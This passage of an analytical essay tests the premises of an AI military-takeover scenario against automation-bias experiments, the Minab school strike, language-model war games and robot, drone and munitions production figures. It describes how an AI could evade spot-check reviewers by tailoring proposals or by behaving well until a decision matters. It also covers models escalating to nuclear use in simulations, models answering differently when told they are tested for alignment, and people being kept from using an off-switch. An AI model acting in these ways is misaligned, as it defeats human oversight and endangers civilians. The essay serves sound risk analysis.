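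Analysts draw different recommendations from this evidence. Probasco and colleagues argue that America should respond to China's rapid prototyping by reforming how it buys weapons and adopting AI responsibly. CSET earlier advised avoiding an arms race and weighing the downsides of each system first, though it was unsure whether China would respond to American restraint. Both are reasonable responses to a rival that is experimenting, but neither would justify giving an AI command of a campaign.

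In the game between two states, the tipping point at a 3% risk was about a 48% chance that the rival was delegating. The public evidence about command seems far too thin to support an estimate that high for either America or China today. Leaders could still reach one by reading journal articles as descriptions of existing forces. An AI like Agent-5 could encourage that mistake by translating real PLA articles accurately without mentioning that most of what they describe is still an idea.

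## How much of the decision people still make

Official rules in America and China leave people in command, but AI could take over decisions in practice without any change to those rules. Officers who stopped checking what they approved could end up like the authorities in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, who almost always say yes to the AI. This is most likely to happen with decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of scrutiny of such software to a flawed presumption about human control.

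### Why people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to do nothing because the system gave no warning, which they call an error of omission.

People can also trust machines too little, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

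Checking a system that is nearly always right seems like wasted effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore lead people to check it less carefully, although the total number of mistakes may still fall because there are fewer bad proposals to miss.

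Time pressure makes it harder to compare a proposal with other evidence. So does a large number of proposals, and an officer who has just approved 200 sound ones has little reason to expect trouble from the next. But the most serious problem may be a lack of independent information. An officer who sees only the software's own summary can check only whether it is internally consistent, however much time they have.

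### Nine countries and one military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including America, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In each round they first gave an answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The recommendation supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing.

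Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. The chance of deferring to the AI in this way was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with a modest amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Deferring wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

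Participants switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Telling them that the AI had been extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 points. This fits the idea that people rely more on a machine when they are less able to judge for themselves.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They concentrated on easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by eye. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with good advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

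Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, so in this task excessive distrust was a much commoner mistake than excessive trust.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI help to explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but they can't prove it. The cadets had volunteered, took part three years after the civilians, and were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. They are also future officers who have not yet had to approve a real strike, and Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned and mid-career officers. Their design could detect only errors of commission, not errors of omission.

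Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and cared little whether it was a human or a machine. This is sensible if the claims about testing are true, but it could make a takeover easier if they are false. OpenBrain also assures the President that it has tested its systems extensively.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the system's automated tracking and in its method of telling friend from foe contributed to both accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The system's mistakes would have mattered less if the organisation had expected its crews to question them.

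Destroying a friendly aircraft is an obvious error, and an army that loses one will investigate. But when software helps an army pick out suspected fighters in a city, the army may never learn how often the software was wrong.

### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel has used programs called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. In 2024 Israeli journalists, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that reviewers spent about twenty seconds on each person Lavender marked. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They also think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders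 were willing to accept.

If that is right, people did make an important decision, though they made it for many targets at once. Suppose a program scores every suspect from 0 to 100, and a commander lowers the cut-off from 90 to 80. The target list gets longer and probably contains a higher share of mistakes. The commander has decided roughly how many mistakes to accept, but the program determines which people are on the list. People disagree about whether anyone then examines each name closely enough to take one off.

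### The first day of the Iran war

Kahn and colleagues report that before the war with Iran, one American corps used the Maven Smart System with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Preparing proposed target lists could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, but in this war Maven helped staff do much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting.

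Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says people kept the final decision on what to attack and when. The public accounts don't identify who approved each target or how long that person spent on it. The Trump administration made the biggest decision, which was to order an overwhelming air assault. But officials told Bloomberg that this order left people less time to finalise the targets.

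That day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so its findings are known only through officials who spoke to Bloomberg. By their account, the main American targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but by about 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and satellite images from 2018 showed a football field. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and no one from those teams reviewed the site before the attack.

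Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that investigators found some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Palantir's AI system, Maven, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

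Palantir could be right about its software and the investigators right about the staff. If the staff assumed that the system would warn them about old intelligence, but it wasn't meant to, then nobody was checking for it. This would be an error of omission, which the experiments with aircraft couldn't measure. It would also be closer to an actual handover than a hurried signature is, because the staff would have left a task to the software without checking that the software was doing it.

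### The arithmetic of review

If R reviewers are on duty and the software makes P proposals an hour, each proposal can get 60R/P minutes of one reviewer's time. The table shows this time for a headquarters that works around the clock.

| Proposals per day | 5 reviewers on duty | 20 reviewers on duty | 100 reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 minutes | 288 minutes | 1,440 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes | 29 minutes | 144 minutes |
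| 10,000 | 43 seconds | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes per proposal to find a recent satellite image, look for signs of civilian use and ask another office what it knows. Twenty reviewers working around the clock could then check 960 proposals a day, just short of the number of targets struck on the first day of the Iran war. Keeping twenty on duty would take sixty people working eight-hour shifts. At 10,000 proposals a day, the headquarters would need 209 reviewers on duty at all times.

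This isn't an estimate of what happened in February. Planners may have had far more time if they vetted many of the targets long before the war, or less if they also considered many targets that they rejected.

Approval stops being a check when the reviewer has too little time to consult information from outside the software. The reviewer can then judge only whether the proposal looks right, and an extra ten seconds hardly helps. A reviewer who has plenty of time but no other source of information is limited in the same way.

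The approval rate barely shows how carefully people review the AI's proposals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed attacks are wrongful. A careful reviewer who catches 18 of them approves 982 proposals, or 98.2%, while a hurried one who catches 2 approves 998, or 99.8%. The first lets through 2 wrongful attacks and the second 18. The approval rate in *AI 2027* would by itself be compatible with good supervision, but the story also makes clear that nobody can judge what the AI is proposing.

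Armies are unlikely to hire enough reviewers, because doing so would cancel much of the labour they hoped to save. If an AI commander issued 2,000 orders an hour and each took half an hour to review, the army would need 1,000 reviewers on duty at all times. But when software lets twenty people do the work of 2,000, some of the people it replaces might have noticed that something was wrong.

The problem is different in operational command, where a general choosing which front to reinforce may have days to think and only one plan to consider. But there is no recognition guide for a campaign plan, as there was for the aircraft in the experiments, and the intelligence behind the plan may have come through the same software. He may have to approve the plan and judge it by its results, like the officials in Christiano's story. There is no public evidence that software had this kind of influence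 over the aims of the Iran war.

### Language models in simulated command

If people approve nearly everything an AI proposes, the AI's own inclinations start to determine what the army does. Researchers have looked for those inclinations by having language models run countries in war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had models play the leaders of eight imaginary nations. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

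In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

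At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when the scenario had a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of its matches, partly because opponents predicted restraint from its earlier play. Payne leaves open whether it exploited its reputation intentionally. Either way, an army that watched a model behave cautiously for months in peacetime would learn little about how it would behave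 when it was about to lose.

Several features of these games make them poor forecasts. Payne himself says that 21 games is a small number. The rules also give territory to whichever side escalates more, so a model that refuses to concede may just be playing well. The models are told that one of the two leaders is a risk-taker. No humans played, and they might also have resorted to nuclear weapons under these rules. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with human national security experts, in a simulated crisis between America and China. According to Payne, they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was described.

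This sensitivity may be the most useful finding for an army that wants to test an AI before relying on it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated each scenario ten times in its original form and ten times with an added sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

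That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers for 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 of the 20 afterward. This shift happened mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall.

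Chupilkin doesn't claim the models were being deceptive, and a more cautious answer to a question about values could be innocent. But a defence ministry that announced it was testing a model's values would get a flattering result. The baseline scores are also hard to reconcile with Payne's games. A rating of about 21 out of 100 for starting a war suggests a fairly reluctant model, while the models in the games used nuclear weapons almost every time. The models and the questions were different, and one experiment rewarded escalation, so neither result is much evidence of what a model would recommend to a real headquarters.

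### When review improves on human judgment

People make many mistakes without AI. The Vincennes crew overruled a correct identification, the cadets turned down good advice in 44% of trials, and the warning about Minab was in a separate system for years. Software that compared the two databases might have saved the school. Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Zee News reports that someone familiar with the tool told Bloomberg it had already found some anomalies.

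A person and a machine can make far fewer errors together than either would alone if they reach their answers separately. Suppose an analyst misjudges 10% of 1,000 sites and an AI misjudges 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 5 sites, and they will disagree about another 140. If a further review settles 90% of those disagreements correctly, 14 errors will remain, for a total of 19, compared with 100 for the analyst alone and 50 for the AI alone.

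This depends on the mistakes being unrelated. If the analyst and the AI both rely on the same outdated database, they will be wrong about the same school, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Reviewers therefore need their own sources. It may also help if they record a judgment before seeing the AI's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs make people think critically about the software's output and verify it independently.

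Armies could also test their reviewers by planting known bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many get through. If they can't check every proposal properly, they could check a random sample. With 20 bad proposals in 1,000, a thorough review of 100 has an 88% chance of finding at least one, and finding one might prompt a wider investigation. But most of the other bad proposals would go ahead in the meantime.

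These methods could make armed forces more careful than they were before AI if the systems' mistakes are unintentional. They are less useful against an AI that makes mistakes deliberately. It could learn which sources the reviewers consult and propose only what those sources would support. It could also behave perfectly until a proposal mattered enough, and reviewers who check one proposal in ten would have only a 10% chance of checking that one.

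## Whether factories could be built and run this way

Even if all its orders are approved, an AI can command only the weapons and robots that factories have made. The fifth premise is that industry under AI direction could make enough of them, soon enough, for control of them to matter.

Kokotajlo and colleagues cover this in a few paragraphs of their scenario. In mid-2028, America and China set up networks of special economic zones, where the government waives ordinary regulations and an AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and Agent-5 uses phones and glasses to guide human workers through every detail of building factories whose designs are generations ahead of existing ones. Some of the output goes to consumers and the armed forces, but most goes into building more factories. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. Without the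 outside economy, they would double in size about once a year, and trade makes them grow faster.

The story doesn't specify what counts as a robot. This matters because the world already makes more than a million drones a month but only a few thousand humanoids.

### Where the yearly doubling comes from

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the robot build-up to America's mobilization in the Second World War, when it converted car factories to make planes and tanks and redirected raw materials to the military. In their scenario, an AI converts existing factories to make robots. The robots help build better factories, which make better robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one.

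Their evidence for the speed is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This seems right. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) put a car factory's output at about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year. If a car weighs 1.8 tonnes, that is nearly two tonnes a year for each square metre of floor. A concrete floor 20 centimetres thick weighs about half a tonne per square metre, which leaves plenty of weight for the walls, roof and machines.

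But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A car factory buys its steel, glass and chips from other companies, and it can't make the presses it uses. For it to copy itself, the steelworks, the chip plant and the toolmaker would have to copy themselves too.

Forethought's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, which the scenario largely endorses, divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the factories copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The glasses in *AI 2027* belong to the first stage and the yearly doubling to the second, but in the story, much of both stages has to happen within six months.

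Software already directs some manual work. The delivery company DHL has given warehouse workers smart glasses that show them which items to pick, and has reported productivity gains of about 15%. Agent-5 would be a far better manager, although a new worker wearing the glasses would still lack a welder's manual skill.

Binder (2026) addresses the supply chain problem in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The most recent set covers 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry holds.

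A made-up example with one product shows why automation would matter so much. Suppose $100 of machinery makes $90 of goods a year after subtracting the cost of materials and power, which people can either consume or use as more machinery. Each year $10 of machinery wears out. By Binder's figure, people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. That takes $72 and replacing worn-out machinery takes $10, so $8 is left for expansion and the stock of machinery doubles in nine years. If people consumed nothing, $80 would be left and the stock would double in about 14 months. Nobody invests like that today because there would be no workers for the new machines, but an economy that could manufacture its workers wouldn't have this problem.

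Binder calculates the fastest rate at which all 402 industries could grow together without any running short of what it buys from the others. By this calculation, a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changes the result, because they are a small share of everything the economy must produce.

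Building an army would slow this growth, because output used for weapons can't be used to build factories. Binder estimates that the economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. The generals in *AI 2027* want weapons within a few months, which would leave less output for the AI's planned expansion.

He also answers several objections. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals wouldn't slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years. Regulation might stop factories in one country, but the profits would be so large that some other country would allow them.

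These are good reasons to think an industrial explosion would happen eventually if AI could do human work at a competitive cost, but they don't show that it would happen quickly enough for the scenario. When Binder models the transition from today's economy, overall production takes several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation takes about four. Machine tools are in short supply from the start. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error, which is reasonable when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but in a takeover scenario the AI would still need people during those years.

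### A twentyfold increase in six months

The zones have roughly six months, from mid-2028 to the end of the year, to reach a million robots a month. The number of times output must double is

doublings = log₂(target output ÷ starting output)

and the time available for each doubling is six months divided by that number.

One starting point is industrial robots, mostly arms that weld, lift or assemble. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025. That is about 50,000 a month, so output would have to grow twentyfold, or double 4.3 times, to reach a million a month. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. With steady growth, that would mean about 63,000 a month in 2028, which would still have to double four times.

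Humanoid robot production starts from a much lower level, and estimates of shipments vary widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, or about 3,700 a month. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 19,100. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry group's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000. The disagreement makes little difference here, because doubling the starting figure removes only one of the roughly eight doublings needed.

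Output will also grow before 2028. In an illustrative case, Denain and Rivière put humanoid robot production at about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, doubling every nine months. If that trend continued, production would be about 26,000 a month by mid-2028.

| Starting point | Robots a month | Doublings needed | Doubling time for a six-month ramp | Time needed at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
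| Industrial robots, 2025 | 50,000 | 4.3 | 42 days | 4.3 years |
| Industrial robots, 2028 forecast | 63,000 | 4.0 | 46 days | 4.0 years |
| Humanoids, early 2026, Counterpoint | 3,700 | 8.1 | 23 days | 8.1 years |
| Humanoids, early 2026, Chinese claim | 6,700 | 7.2 | 25 days | 7.2 years |
| Humanoids, mid-2028 if trends hold | 26,000 | 5.2 | 35 days | 5.2 years |

At the scenario's rate of one doubling a year, output grows by only 41% in six months. To reach a million a month in December, the zones would already have to be making about 710,000 a month in July. Robots that build robot factories would therefore account for less than a third of the final output, and converted plants would have to supply the rest almost immediately. Trade with the ordinary economy would shorten the doubling time, but even the easiest of these cases would require a doubling time of about six weeks instead of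 a year.

No wartime precedent comes close to a twentyfold rise in six months, which is equivalent to 400 times a year. Of the cases that Denain and Rivière collected, the fastest growth was in American synthetic rubber production during the Second World War, at 4.65 times a year, followed by American tank production at 4.47 times. At the rate for rubber, production of industrial robots would rise from 63,000 a month in mid-2028 to a million a month in about spring 2030, a few months before Consensus-1 attacks in the story.

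A superintelligent AI might do much better than the people who managed those wartime industries. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, produced its first complete bombers there in the autumn of 1942, and reached its peak of about one an hour in 1944. Much of the delay came from redoing tooling and from inexperienced workers. An AI that got the tooling right the first time and trained every worker individually could plausibly have saved a year or more, but the scenario requires it to save nearly all the time Ford took.

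### Buildings, workers and gears

Converting a plant is faster than building one, at least in America. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a car factory takes 6 to 10 months, citing Ford's Louisville plant, which took 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. A new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. In China it usually takes 10 to 12 months and can take as little as 6 to 9. Tesla's Shanghai factory was producing trial cars eight months after groundbreaking.

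So even the fastest ordinary refit would take up the entire second half of 2028. The timeline in *AI 2027* could still work if the conversions began earlier. OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in November 2027, and a few months of quiet preparation wouldn't contradict anything in the story.

Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Making a million a month would take about 24. They expect that building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The humanoid maker Agility plans to employ 500 people in a factory of 70,000 square feet, and at that density 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers. Hiring either number is manageable if AI has just put millions of people out of work.

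Parts are a harder problem, especially precision reducers. An electric motor spins fast with little force, and a reducer is a set of gears that slows it down so it can lift a heavy limb. In Denain and Rivière's reference design, a humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Twelve million humanoids would need 72 million planetary and 48 million cycloidal reducers, 24 times current production of each.

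Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase in reducers by 2030 is plausible if demand is strong enough. Reducers only need to be accurate to within micrometres, so a good machine shop can make them without the clean rooms that chips require. An AI could also ease the shortage by designing robots that need fewer reducers, with wheels instead of legs or simple grippers instead of hands. Dexterous hands like Tesla's, however, could triple the number of reducers per robot or more.

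Cost is less of an obstacle. Binder uses $30,000 as an example price for a robot and calculates that one working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. At that price, a million robots a month would cost $360 billion a year, about a quarter of the proposed American defence budget.

Denain and Rivière think that, with human managers throughout and a surge in demand at the end of 2027, the world could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids and 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030, or more than a million robots a month in total. The scenario's number is therefore believable without superintelligence, but for the whole world and about two years later than in the story. The estimate assumes that robots will be useful enough for people to want millions of them.

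Denain and Rivière report that most of today's humanoid robots can't do much productive work and that people mainly buy them for research or marketing. According to Counterpoint Research, 13% of humanoids went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics in the first half of 2026.

### Drones have already passed a million a month

Flying robots, by contrast, are made in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, including civilian ones, or 1.3 million a month.

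Ukraine alone now claims to make 10 million drones a year (about 830,000 a month), more than half of that 2025 world total. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that the president gave this figure in July 2026, with a target of 20 million. The number is hard to check. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a figure of 8 to 9 million just for FPV drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. He said Ukraine was making even more bombers and interceptors, which would put the total well above the president's figure.

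The trend in Ukraine's drone production is clearer than the total. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in October that drone deliveries to its procurement agency had risen to almost 3.7 times the level of a year before, and contracts to 5.5 times. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) presents this as growth in production, but these figures measure purchases, which can grow faster than output if the ministry takes over buying from volunteers and individual units.

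Ukraine mass-produced drones largely without the industry that *AI 2027* imagines. Denain and Rivière describe production of first-person-view (FPV) drones starting in small workshops and passing 2 million a year with no traditional factories at first. People design the drones, order the parts, and do much of the assembly by hand.

So the fifth premise's claim about weapons is already close to true without AI. A government that put Ukraine's drone output under an AI's command would give the AI a very large force within months. These drones mostly fly short distances, however, and millions of them have helped Ukraine hold a front line but not win the war. They also can't repair a power station or make more drones, so an AI with ten million of them would still depend on people for that work, which only general-purpose robots could take over.

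China also dominates production of humanoid robots. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026, TechRepublic reports. In 2025, Tesla and Figure, two of the best-known American makers, each shipped at most a few hundred, while the Chinese firms AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, according to Fortune (2026). If American production were 600 a year, or 50 a month, reaching a million a month in about six months would take more than 14 doublings, one every 13 days.

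A Chinese company, DJI, also makes most of the world's small civilian drones. Beijing doesn't publish its military drone output.

This complicates the race in *AI 2027*, where America leads because its AI is a few months ahead. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and American factories almost 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If both countries doubled those numbers every year, America would need a head start of more than three years to match China. Agent-5 might make up the difference with better designs. But an American president who understood these figures might worry more about Chinese factories than Chinese software, and would have even more reason to let an AI run American factories.

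### What American factories have managed

The Pentagon has been much slower than Ukraine. Its Replicator programme, which it dissolved in late 2025, was supposed to field several thousand drones and other uncrewed systems by August of that year. According to press reports, it had delivered only hundreds by then.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme buys cheap attack drones from several companies in successive rounds. In December 2025 Hegseth promised tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Some come from Ukraine. According to UA.News, the Pentagon placed an additional order with the Ukrainian company F-Drones for 1,320 drones, which is about 70 minutes of Ukraine's drone production by Zelensky's figure. UA.News also reports that on 1 July 2026 Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones bound for the US Army.

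Anduril's factory near Columbus, Ohio, is the closest American counterpart to a plant in the zones. The company announced in January 2025 that the factory would cost around $1 billion, have about five million square feet of floor space and eventually make tens of thousands of autonomous systems a year. It planned to begin production in mid-2026, about 18 months after the announcement. Anduril doesn't intend the factory itself to be autonomous. It expects to employ about 4,000 people there, and says it designs its weapons so that workers with ordinary manufacturing skills can build them.

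More factories wouldn't help without enough explosives. A million drones a month, each carrying one kilogram of explosive, would need 1,000 tonnes a month. That would fill about 93,000 of the US Army's standard 155-millimetre shells, and the Army has spent years trying to reach 100,000 shells a month. America stopped making TNT in 1986. In November 2024 the Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky, which is due to be finished in 2028. Denain and Rivière find that combined American and European shell production has grown about 1.7-fold a year since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, much more slowly than production grew in the wartime cases from the 1940s.

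Drone motors need strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export some of these metals and magnets. An American AI could order the motors tomorrow and still have to wait for a Chinese official. (In the race ending, Agent-5 has a secret ally advising that official's government, which might help.)

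### Designing, buying and building

Designers decide what a weapon can do, buyers decide which weapons the country gets, and builders determine how many arrive. In the zones, an AI designs the weapons and plans their production, while generals still appear to do the buying. An AI that controlled only the design could hide something in the software of every drone, but it couldn't make anyone order the drones.

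AI has a small, mostly clerical role in American military purchasing. For several years the Army has used a program called DORA to look up prospective contractors in federal databases and gather the information an official needs to judge whether they are fit for the work. Since December 2025, Pentagon staff have also been able to draft documents with commercial chatbots through a portal called GenAI.mil. These uses belong in the first two rows of the scale of delegation.

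Three later steps still need people. Under the Constitution, Congress must appropriate money before the Treasury can pay it out. Only a contracting officer, an official with a written warrant, can normally commit the government to a contract. And a government representative has to accept the finished goods, usually after an inspection or test.

Appropriation is the strongest of these checks, as Hegseth's trouble getting his $50 billion shows. But it wouldn't necessarily stop the zones, because in the story private investors pay for the factories, and Congress would have to fund only the weapons.

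A contracting officer's signature is a weaker check because one contract can cover any number of drones, and signing for 12 million takes no longer than signing for 1,200. If an AI had written the requirement, compared the bids and drafted the justification, the officer would be in much the same position as someone signing an AI's target list.

Acceptance takes more work as output rises. If inspectors spent ten minutes on each of a million robots a month, the government would need about 1,000 of them working full time, which it could afford. The inspectors would find loose wires and weak motors, but ten minutes with a working robot wouldn't reveal what its software would do under different orders.

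### What a government could waive

The zones rely on the government waiving red tape, so the time they could save depends on how much of the delay comes from rules. The table separates regulatory barriers from other barriers.

| Barrier | What a government could waive | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and buildings | Permits, zoning and environmental reviews | Construction and refitting |
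| Money | Some limits on how officials spend it | Appropriations, unless private investors pay |
| Contracts | Much of the competition and paperwork | Finding suppliers that can deliver |
| Testing | The requirement to test | The risk that untested weapons fail |
| Electricity | Permits for power stations and cables | Years of building |
| Reducers and machine tools | Very little | Expanding the suppliers first |
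| Explosives | Some safety and environmental rules | New chemical plants, and more accidents |
| Magnets | Its own trade and mining rules | China's export licences |

Testing requirements look like the most tempting ones to waive. UA.News reports that Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment for purchase in the first eight months of 2026, or about six a day. A ministry can work that fast partly because troops at the front soon find out which models are bad. America in 2028 would be at peace, so it would have only its own trials and Agent-5's simulations to go by.

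The difference in construction times between China and the West gives a rough limit on how much time waivers could save in building factories. New plants take 6 to 9 months in China at best and at least two years in most Western countries. Some of that gap comes from China's nearby suppliers and experienced builders, which waivers can't provide. Even if American waivers closed the gap completely, the fastest new plant would open at about the time the story's zones are already making a million robots a month.

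## Whether the handover could be taken back

The sixth premise is that if officials began to suspect the AI running the factories and drone forces of *AI 2027*, they couldn't take back control, or could do so only with consequences they wouldn't accept. The AI could make an off-switch useless if it commanded the guards at the data centre or had copied itself elsewhere. Even if the switch still worked, officials might not be willing to use it.

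American rules mostly address whether the off switch works. The directive's procedures are meant to ensure, in Gallego's words, that autonomous weapons "allow for termination". But people are likely to become unwilling to use the switch before it stops working, because an AI that can't yet resist a shutdown needs people to leave it running until it can.

### Why people might leave it running

Before the Iran war, twenty people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had once needed more than 2,000. If an army disbanded the larger cell and then stopped trusting the software, it would have to train replacements. Suppose each experienced person can train four others a year. Twenty people would become 100 after one year, 500 after two and 2,500 after three. An army that had kept 200 experienced people would get back to 2,000 in about a year and a half. Recalling retired officers would speed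 this up, and the trainers' other duties would slow it down. Keeping the extra 180 people in practice would cost little for the protection it gives, but it would look like a waste of money in every year that the software worked.

Some forces have no manual version to go back to. If software coordinates 10,000 drones and the army has 500 pilots who can each fly one at a time, switching off the software leaves at least 95% of the drones on the ground. Training more pilots would help only if the drones had manual controls.

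A rival could exploit the gap while a state took back command. The race premise is therefore stronger after the handover than before it, because the state may no longer have the army it had before it delegated. Withdrawing during a war would be even harder. In Rodriguez's interview, Scharre asks how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed. The circuit breakers he favours would do little good if only one side had them.

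Officials have no agreed sign that would justify taking back command. If a general moves troops towards the capital without orders, everyone knows it might be a coup. But software often behaves in unintended ways, and the right response is usually to fix the bug. In *AI 2027*, the probes that detect Agent-4 thinking about takeover are known for false alarms. Unless officials settle in advance what evidence would be enough, they will argue about each case while still depending on the system.

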